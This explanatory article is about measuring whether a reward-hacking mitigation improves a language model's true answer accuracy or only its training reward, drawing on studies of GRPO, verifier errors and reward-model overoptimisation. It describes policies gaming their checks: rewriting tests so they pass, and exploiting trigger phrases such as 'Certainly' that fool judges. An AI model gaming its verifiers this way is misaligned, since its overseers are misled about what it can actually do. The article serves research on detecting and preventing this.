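# Measuring whether a reward-hacking mitigation improves final-answer accuracy or only the reward score

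## The reward score, the correct answer and what a mitigation changes

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve a language model at mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. The model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the first model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The model being trained is the *policy*, the program or model that scores its answers is the *verifier*, and the score is the *training reward*. Many papers call the score the proxy reward because it stands in for what the developers want, a correct answer.

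*Reward hacking* means earning training reward through a fault in the verifier or the environment without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to write code that passes a test may rewrite the test instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a case in which reward rose during training while performance fell on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems. A *mitigation* is any change to the reward, data, prompt, environment or optimisation that aims to reduce such hacking. Neither rising reward nor falling cheating after a mitigation shows whether the model now gets more problems right.

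### One step of training

A common training algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Take one maths problem. The policy samples a group of answers to it (DeepSeek's developers drew 16 per problem, with 32 problems in each step), and the verifier gives each answer a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then works out an *advantage* for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

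where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s their standard deviation. An answer that scored above its group's average has a positive advantage, and the update makes every token in it (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) more likely. Answers below the average become less likely. Two brakes limit the change: the algorithm clips how far a single update can profit from moving an answer's probability, and it adds a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the starting one.

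For example, suppose the verifier accepts 4 of the 16 answers, with reward 1, and rejects the other 12, with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The formula uses only the rewards, so if one of the four accepted answers is wrong, the update reinforces it as strongly as the other three. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, whether or not they are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

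An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a very simple task. The prompt gives a table that maps each of the digits 1 and 2 to a pair of digits, followed by six digits to convert, and the policy has to write the twelve-digit result. The verifier checks only the last pair. The prompt also contains a hint from which the policy can copy a response with a correct last pair. Copying the hint earns the same reward as doing the whole conversion, so GRPO cannot reinforce the conversion over copying.

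### Four kinds of verifier and two kinds of error

The simplest verifier is an *answer-matching rule*, which extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key. For code, the verifier usually runs the program on a *test suite*, a set of prepared cases, and checks the results. Someone has to supply the key or the tests. A *reward model*, which needs neither, is a neural network that maps a problem and a response to a number. Developers train it on responses labelled right or wrong, on pairs of responses of which one is better, or on numerical ratings (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). A *language-model judge* reads the response and writes a verdict, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. These last two categories overlap. Liu and colleagues treat judges as "generative" reward models, which write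 a critique and derive the score from it, whereas "discriminative" reward models output only the score.

One project may use several of these. DeepSeek's developers scored maths with a rule and code with test cases. They used reward models only for general requests because they had observed that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning.

All four make two kinds of mistake. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 1/3 and the policy writes 12/36. The two are equal, but a rule that compares them as strings rejects the policy's answer. This is a *false negative*, and the example comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Now suppose the policy writes 1/4 and a judge accepts it because the response opens with "Let's solve this problem step by step". This is a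 *false positive*, and the same paper cites earlier work in which judges accepted wrong answers for this reason. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts.

Rule-based verifiers tend to err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares them with model-based verifiers on mathematics and finds that the model-based ones do better on a fixed set of answers but are easier to hack. Rule-based verifiers can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi mention one that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger.

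### Three numbers an evaluator can report

Training reward takes no extra work to report because the training run already computes it, but it often combines several measures. DeepSeek's team trained one model with a format reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, weighted equally with the accuracy reward. Another model got a bonus for keeping its reasoning in one language. A rise in the total may therefore partly reflect tidier formatting.

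*Final-answer accuracy* is the share of problems on which the policy's final answer is correct according to a *reference grader*, a measure of correctness used only for evaluation and never for training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed a task that provides such a grader. The policy gets two files and can edit both. One contains a list of numbers, a target and a blank for an arithmetic expression that reaches the target, and the other contains the test. The training reward is 1 if the test returns True, even if the policy has changed the test. The reference grader evaluates the expression against the original numbers and target. Where no exact answer exists, the reference grader has to be weaker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with medical and scientific questions, uses the majority vote of a panel of judges separate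 from the judge that supplies the training reward.

Measuring the *hack rate*, the share of outputs that earn reward by hacking, requires both the reward and some evidence that the policy did not earn it by solving the task. In Countdown-Code, a wrong expression can pass only if the policy has altered one of the files, so a reward of 1 with a wrong answer is always a hack. The evidence is less clear in most tasks. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just have a bug, so on two ordinary coding benchmarks they had a language model read each solution and flag the hacks. Any mistakes the model makes carry over into the measured hack rate. Its labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

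A hack rate also needs a denominator. Khalifa and colleagues divide by the solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise have a hack rate of zero and look robust. Dividing by all outputs gives a smaller figure, sometimes much smaller, which measures the share of the model's total output that is hacked. Either denominator is defensible if the author states which one they used. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) defines hacking differently, as the gap between the proxy reward and a "gold" reward from untampered tests. Computing such a gap from two averages lets false negatives cancel false positives, so a verifier that wrongly accepts 10% of outputs and wrongly rejects another 10% shows no gap.

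### What a mitigation changes

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts mitigations by theory into those that make the reward a richer description of the goal, those that restrain the optimisation, and those that let the evaluator and the policy develop together. When planning a measurement, it is more useful to sort them by which part of the training run they affect.

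A mitigation may replace or repair the *verifier*. *TinyV* (2025), for example, adds a small language model to a rule-based checker to recover correct answers that the rules reject. Other mitigations *penalise detected hacks* or clean the *training data*. Khalifa and colleagues found that about 1.2% of the worked solutions they collected from a stronger model were hacks, and in one condition they removed these before training. Others change the *prompt*, either by forbidding the hack or by telling the model to exploit the loophole during training and dropping that instruction at test time (inoculation prompting). Still others change the *environment*, for instance by making the test file read-only, or the *optimisation*, say with a heavier KL penalty.

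The first two of these change the reward that the training log records for the same answer. A verifier that stops rejecting 12/36 raises the average reward immediately, before the policy has learnt anything. Penalties lower it. In Khalifa and colleagues' version, a correct solution receives 1, a failure receives 0 and a hack receives 1 − p, where p is 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The invented figures below use this rule with p = 0.50 for three policies that each produce 1,000 outputs, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

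| Policy | Correct | Hacks | Plain failures | Mean reward, no penalty | Mean reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Treated, outcome A | 600 | 0 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Treated, outcome B | 400 | 0 | 600 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The logged reward ends at 0.80 in the untreated run and at 0.60 in the treated run of outcome A. The reward is 20 points lower even though the treated policy solves 20 percentage points more of the problems. The penalised score is also ambiguous on its own, because a policy that cheats on 40% of its outputs and one that never cheats can both score 0.60.

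Cai and colleagues describe a correction that can change the reward curve without changing the trained policy. If the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates are known, one can correct the reward by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by one minus the sum of both rates. With invented rates of 0.1 for false positives and 0.2 for false negatives, a policy whose answers the verifier accepts 80% of the time has a mean reward of 0.80 before the correction and 1.00 after it. But GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this kind of rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore warn that a correction applied before that step leaves the update unchanged.

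The same cancellation limits what a penalty can do. Leaving aside any format reward, a group that contains only hacks and failures has the same advantages whether a hack earns 1 or 0.5, and the hacks still get higher advantages than the failures. The penalty changes the update only for problems where the policy produced at least one correct answer as well as a hack.

Changes to the data, prompt, environment or optimisation normally don't change the scoring formula, so the two reward curves at least share a scale. But in PPO, developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, so a heavier penalty lowers any curve that includes it. Locking the test file keeps the scores at 0 and 1 but changes what a 1 means, because the model can no longer earn one by editing the tests.

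### The question, and two others that resemble it

The quantity to measure is the final-answer accuracy of the policy trained with the mitigation minus that of the policy from an *untreated run*. An untreated run is a training run with the same starting model, problems, number of steps and settings, but without the mitigation. The same reference grader marks both policies on the same test problems.

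Measuring a mitigation's effect on accuracy requires a comparison with a run without it, not just with the starting model, because training against a flawed verifier often improves accuracy anyway. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on their hackable task, only two learnt to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. If those six had been trained with a mitigation that did nothing, a comparison with the starting models would still have shown an improvement.

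Reward curves answer the question badly because they vary two things together. Write V₀ and V₁ for the mean reward under the original and the changed scoring, and P₀ and P₁ for the untreated and treated policies. Then the difference between the ends of the two curves is

V₁(P₁) − V₀(P₀) = [V₁(P₁) − V₁(P₀)] + [V₁(P₀) − V₀(P₀)]

The second bracket is the difference between two scores of the same policy, so it reflects only the change of metric. In outcome A it accounts for the entire fall of 0.20. The first bracket compares two policies on one scale, but that scale is still the training reward. In outcome A this bracket is zero, even though accuracy rises from 40% to 60%.

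Whether the verifier improved is a separate question that can be answered without any training. The evaluator counts the errors that the old and new verifiers make on a fixed set of answers whose correctness is known. The new verifier can make fewer errors and still not produce a better policy. Liu and colleagues caution that a reward model's accuracy on such a set may not match its usefulness in reinforcement learning.

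Whether hacking fell can be determined by comparing the hack rates of the two runs, measured with the same detector and denominator. In Outcome B, hacks fall from 400 to none, but accuracy stays at 40% because every former hack has become a plain failure. *Right in the Right Way* reports a similar result for two training methods that don't use the verifier's reward. Both show little hacking and no meaningful gain in accuracy.

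## Why the reward can rise while accuracy stays flat

Suppose a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Three quantities then determine the mean training reward R: the policy's accuracy q, the true-positive rate t (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts) and the false-positive rate f. Correct answers make up a share q of the output and earn t on average. Incorrect answers make up the other 1 − q and earn f. Hence

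R = tq + f(1 − q) = f + (t − f)q = f + Jq

where J = t − f is *Youden's J*, which measures how much more often the verifier accepts a correct answer than an incorrect one. A perfect verifier has f = 0 and J = 1, so its reward equals accuracy. With any other verifier, t and f can change during training even if nobody touches the verifier, because they are averages over the answers the policy currently writes. These invented cases show the effect:

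| | q | t | f | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The verifier accepts more of the wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The verifier accepts more of the correct answers | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy rises, but t falls | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the reward rises by 20 points but the policy solves no more problems than before. The third row shows a more benign case, in which the policy has learnt to write its answers in a form that the verifier recognises. In the last row, accuracy rises by 30 points but the reward doesn't change, which can happen when a policy starts to solve problems whose answers the verifier handles badly. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

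The gap between reward and accuracy is the share of all answers that the verifier wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects: R − q = f(1 − q) − (1 − t)q. Cai and colleagues counted both errors on 500 competition maths problems answered by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its reward is 10.4 points below accuracy. A language-model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, so its reward is 17.4 points above accuracy. Two training runs from this model, one with each verifier, would have rewards almost 28 points apart before the first update.

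### Why training raises f

Because GRPO reinforces every accepted answer, right or wrong, training can raise f by selection alone. Among 1,000 answers that match the first row of the table, the verifier accepts 450 of the 500 correct ones and 50 of the 500 wrong ones. If each round of training doubled the weight of every accepted answer relative to every rejected one (an invented simplification), f would rise from 0.10 to 0.18 after one round and to 0.31 after two. Wrong answers that the verifier rejects become rarer, so the ones it accepts make up a growing share of the wrong answers.

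Accuracy also rises in this example, from 50% to 74% after two rounds, because false positives remain only 10% of the accepted answers throughout. For the reward to rise while accuracy stays flat, false positives have to increase faster than accepted correct answers. This can happen on problems the policy cannot solve, where false positives are the only answers rewarded and so get all the reinforcement. It can also happen when the policy can reuse one trick on every problem, such as a phrase that fools a judge, because each correct answer takes its own calculation.

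This requires the verifier to make the same mistake on the same kind of output. If it accepted wrong answers at random, every wrong answer would have the same chance of being accepted, and selection could not raise f. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes *random* errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct, from *systematic* errors, which depend on some property of the problem or the output, such as a keyword or a format. A systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger is an *exploitable* error.

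### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO responds to random errors. Their derivation starts from GRPO's advantage, with s as the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A correct answer earns t on average and an incorrect one f, so the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of an incorrect one by

(t − R)/s − (f − R)/s = J/s

Next, they treat the policy's behaviour on one problem as a choice between a right and a wrong answer, governed by a single parameter z with q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected update moves z in proportion to q(1 − q) times the advantage gap, and a small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) times that amount. Multiplying the two gives the speed at which accuracy changes:

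dq/dτ = η (J/s) q²(1 − q)²

Here τ is training time and η the learning rate. As long as q lies strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction of learning. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 1. If J is negative, the policy unlearns the task. If J is 0, the reward doesn't push accuracy in either direction, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B has gained on one benchmark even from random rewards, for reasons still in dispute. Noise that makes J smaller but still positive slows the climb without changing the outcome. At J = 0.5, for example, training needs roughly twice as many steps. A policy that starts at exactly q = 0 never learns, because it has no correct answer to reinforce.

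To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems and added artificial errors to the test results. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But after two passes over the data, the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 20.8 without noise. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

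The equation suggests why false positives do more harm here than false negatives. At an accuracy of 10%, a verifier with t = 0.3 and f = 0 rejects nearly everything, so s is small (0.17) and the advantage gap is 1.76. A verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.7 has the same J, but s is 0.44 and the gap is only 0.68. A weak policy therefore learns faster from a verifier that misses correct answers than from one that accepts wrong ones, even though J is equal.

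Real verifiers can come close to the boundary at J = 0. In Cai and colleagues' counts, the judge wrongly accepted 33.6% of all answers and wrongly rejected 16.2%. Dividing the first share by 1 − q gives f, and dividing the second by q gives 1 − t, so J is at most about 0.04 for any value of q. If all of that judge's errors were random, a policy would learn from it extremely slowly.

Rad and colleagues' promise of an unchanged end point also assumes that training can run for as long as it needs and that nothing pulls the policy back. Many runs include a KL penalty that does just that. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, start from the same formula for expected reward and add the penalty, with weight λ. In their idealised version of GRPO, each round of training sets the odds of a correct answer to

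q/(1 − q) = [q₀/(1 − q₀)] × exp(J/(λs))

where q₀ is the accuracy of the reference model and s comes from the previous round's policy. The reward pushes the odds up with a strength proportional to J, and the penalty holds them near the reference model's odds. Noise weakens the push and leaves the penalty as it was, so accuracy settles at a strictly lower level, however long training lasts.

The proof doesn't establish how much lower accuracy is under a noisy verifier, and the gap depends heavily on λ. Take a reference model with q₀ = 0.20 and a noisy verifier with t = 0.75 and f = 0.25 (all invented values). With λ = 1, accuracy settles near 0.68 under a perfect verifier and near 0.41 under the noisy one. With λ = 0.04, both settle above 0.999. At least in this idealised model, a light penalty therefore explains little of a large loss in accuracy, and the limited number of training steps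 is a likelier cause.

In practice, the losses from random flips range widely, from 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. Those experiments used a fixed number of passes over the data, a KL penalty and no clipping of the updates. When the experimenters briefly restored clipping, the noisy baseline gained about 6 points, so the unusual set-up may account for part of the losses. The survey also describes experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, against 75.85% with none flipped. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning, so a positive J does not rule out collapse even when the errors are random.

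### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the experimenters could check every answer exactly. They trained two models for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and changed only the verifier between runs. Then they gave each trained model 500 new problems and sampled 16 answers per problem. The table shows the share of correct answers.

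| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
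| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In the run with the "python" trigger, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. The survey describes the trigger as driving accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, but 85.6% is the final accuracy of a separate run with a clean verifier.

Random verifier errors did limited damage. Systematic false negatives did too, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learnt to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learnt to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

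The reward rose while accuracy stayed flat because of the false positive for near misses. By about step 50, f had risen almost to 1. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled. The reward was close to its maximum, but the trained Qwen model still got about 31% of the test problems wrong and the OLMo model about 46%.

The two trigger words had different effects because one of them also changed how the model worked out its answers. When rewarded for "Certainly", the model opened with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When rewarded for "python", it replaced the arithmetic with Python-like code, which it had no means of running, and made up the output.

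Rad and colleagues' equation cannot produce this collapse. A verifier that accepts all correct answers, plus anything containing the trigger, has t = 1. Its J is therefore 1 − f, which is never negative, so under the equation accuracy can rise or stay flat but not fall. The equation fails here because it treats all wrong answers alike and all correct answers alike. In these runs, the reward for an answer depended on its content, and the trigger moved the policy towards a way of writing that produced wrong answers.

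To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger w. They compute the advantage of each of the base model's outputs, using true correctness as the reward, and average it over the outputs that contain w. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be correct more often than other outputs for the same problem. They then did about 60 more training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger.

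Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy ended up repeating the prompt, and its accuracy was 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of initial outputs. The policy stopped writing it and reached 89% accuracy. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, and accuracy then plateaued, at 68% for "to the result".

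The verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to final accuracy. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but final accuracy was lower. An error that ruins training for one policy can also be harmless to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it never found the loophole and learnt about as well as it did with the clean verifier. When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the policies did not exploit it and training was close to normal.

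These errors are invented and the task is easy, while a real verifier may have several faults at once. But the main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They also resemble those seen with the hacked model-based verifier in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, whose errors nobody had planted.

### A test suite with natural holes

Incomplete unit tests accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors are systematic, but a policy may not learn to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one group of runs and from an extended suite of about 105 per task in the other. Everything else was the same, with five random seeds per group and 400 training steps.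 Zhang fixed the main comparison and its margin in advance and scored both groups on 292 held-out tasks using extended tests.

The runs with the leaky tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the runs with the stricter tests. On the held-out tasks, the runs with the stricter tests were ahead by 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The extra reward therefore came with no measurable gain in accuracy, and the leak did accuracy little harm. Both groups improved on the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks. Since they ended with nearly equal accuracy, the difference in reward came almost entirely from the tests that computed it. This is why the part of a reward difference that comes from accuracy needs to be separated from the part that comes from the tests.

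The starting model already produced false positives, programs that pass the original tests but fail the extended ones, before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from this model and marked the tasks where some were false positives. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The overall share of false positives did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in two other small models. Untrained models already wrote most of the characteristic wrong outputs, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none.

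Zhang concludes that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching the policy to exploit the tests. The doubling example above shows the same pattern, with false positives remaining a constant share of the rewarded answers. It also shows that f can rise while this share stays constant, because the denominator of f is wrong answers rather than rewarded ones. The leaky tests had no equivalent of "Certainly", since a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is of no use on the next.

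Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives from the main model and found that only 47.57% were wrong programs. Others failed because the extended tests were faulty or gave the program inputs that the task did not allow. The experiment also covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and a stronger policy trained for longer might find something in the same tests that it could reuse.

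### The older evidence from reward models

Before this work on binary verifiers, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the gap between a proxy and the real objective for reward models that predict which of two responses people prefer. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its score served as the *gold* reward. The researchers used most of the 100,000 pairs of responses it labelled to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold reward.

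They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* samples n answers from a fixed policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The experimenters measured how far each had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n = 1,000 gives about 5.9 and n = 60,000 about 10. The gold reward G, set to zero for the starting policy, followed two different curves:

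best-of-n: G(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly it fades. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so anyone who watches only the proxy will miss it. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores.

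Part of the gap comes from selection on noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance. Then an answer that the proxy scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in gold reward. Picking the top-scoring answers favors errors that raise the score as well as good answers. This mechanism alone would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would not make the gold reward fall. The decline after the peak means that the errors had some other structure, as they did in the "python" runs.

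A KL penalty did not help in these experiments. The policy stopped at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at a given divergence was no higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also caution against comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n at equal divergence, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same gain.

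Although Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, they found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget K, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

If the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of N responses exceeds the average by only about √(2 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and however good the proxy is, the data can't identify a response better than the best of these. The KL budget sets a similar limit, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can favor high-reward responses only to a limited degree.

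Under the new law, when to stop optimising depends on the amount of data. The KL budget should grow with log M, because a smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 12%, if every response in the data is relevant to the prompt.

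In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. Aouad and colleagues tested it with best-of-n and with policy tilting, which reweights a fixed policy's outputs according to the proxy score. Neither method repeatedly updates the policy, which is how the policies in Egashira and colleagues' runs learnt their triggers. The law gives an upper limit on the best possible policy's gain, but it does not predict how far a particular policy's gold reward will fall after the peak.

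## Building a measure of correctness independent of the reward

Gao and colleagues could see the gold reward fall because training did not optimize it. Anyone testing a mitigation likewise needs a reference grader that is kept out of training, and it has to make different mistakes from the training judge. If the judge accepts wrong answers that open with a confident phrase, and the reference grader is a larger model with the same weakness, both scores rise as the policy learns to use the phrase, and the hack looks like a gain in accuracy.

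### Five kinds of grader

| Reference grader | Where it fits | Usual error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic answer matching | Short answers with a trusted key | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms | Very little computing, some time to check the settings |
| Hidden tests | Code | Accepts wrong programs | Writing the tests and checking them |
| Stronger judge or panel | Answers that a rule cannot compare with a key, or that have no key | Accepts wrong answers | A model call per answer, and human labels to validate it |
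| Human labels | Small samples of anything a person can check | Slips in both directions | Expert time |
| Built environment | Research on a mitigation itself | None, if the builders' own check is right | Building it, and doubt about whether results carry over |

A symbolic matcher parses two answers and tests whether they are mathematically equal. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, and the checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

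A checker's accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the open-source library math-verify on 2,000 answers, half of them correct. It correctly graded 83.6% of numerical answers and 72.0% of algebraic expressions, but only 19.4% of multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of text answers. A checker that rejected everything would have scored 50%, so the last two figures probably include answers that the library failed to parse.

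Hidden tests are tests that the policy has not trained on and cannot read. Their usual weakness is that there are too few. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in which expanding the tests 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. Added tests can also wrongly reject correct programs. In an audit of coding environments, tests written by a language model were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the known correct fix. New tests should therefore first run against a program known to be correct.

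Human labels also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on the steps of maths solutions. Only purpose-built environments, such as Countdown-Code or Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, avoid this problem, because a program computes the true outcome. However, their tasks are much simpler than the ones developers care about.

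An evaluator can combine graders according to the direction of their errors. If a symbolic matcher almost never accepts a wrong answer, a judge or a person mainly needs to recheck the answers it rejects. Tests can pass incorrect programs, so with tests the accepted programs need rechecking. In both cases, the evaluator still needs to recheck a small sample of the remaining outputs, because a policy may have learnt to trigger the first grader's rare mistakes.

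### What the grader's settings do to a score

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four configurations of maths checkers without human labelling. It rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so a checker that rejected the result had produced a false negative. Other rewrites changed the meaning on purpose, to catch false positives. The audit used 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts.

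| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 79.9% | 100% |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows show the same library with different settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Under the default setting, whitespace and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, caused 93.0% of the failures. The cascade failed to accept equivalent answers only when it could not parse them. An evaluator who records such a parsing failure as "incorrect" would mistake a software fault for a wrong answer.

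The cascade is also the checker mentioned earlier that accepts large answers off by one. It allows a relative difference of 0.01%, which is exactly how much 10,001 differs from 10,000.

These percentages exaggerate the effect on a real score. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it claims to handle, so the four rows do not cover quite the same answers. Leaving out the 2,000 synthetic reference answers narrows the range to 57.5–88.3%. More importantly, a model does not write every variant equally often, and one that always writes clean answers might lose nothing. Gupta and Joshi cite an effect on actual scores from the report on Tülu 3, an open training recipe, where the choice of answer extraction alone shifted results on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

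Such a shift cancels out of a comparison only if both policies format their answers the same way. Suppose two policies each solve 60% of the problems, but the treated one has started to put a full stop after a quarter of its answers, and the grader rejects those. The evaluator would see 45% for the treated policy against 60% for the other and conclude that the mitigation did harm. Regrading both sets of outputs under a second grader configuration would expose the problem with little effort. This sensitivity to formatting is also a reason to fix the configuration before anyone sees the results, because choosing among settings that move scores by several points can otherwise decide the outcome.

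### Validating a judge against human labels

Yan and colleagues had at least two people label each answer independently, and a third person settled any disagreement. The best model judge, Qwen3-32B, matched these labels 95.8% of the time, and GPT-4o matched them 93.2% of the time. The judges could see the reference answer. Without it, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 74.0%, so a judge should get the reference answer wherever one exists.

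A second set in VerifyBench contains 1,000 harder cases, on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on them, 72.6%. But 709 of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. Overall accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test set, so t and f describe a judge better.

The labelled answers should come from the policies that the judge will grade. Public benchmarks don't test a judge on answers from a policy whose training, over hundreds of steps, rewarded exploiting a verifier's weaknesses. A reasonable procedure is to sample answers at random from the final models of both arms, have annotators label them without seeing the arm or the judge's verdict, and then estimate t and f separately for each arm. Small samples make these estimates imprecise. For example, if the judge accepts 8 of 100 wrong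 answers, its f is 0.08, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.15.

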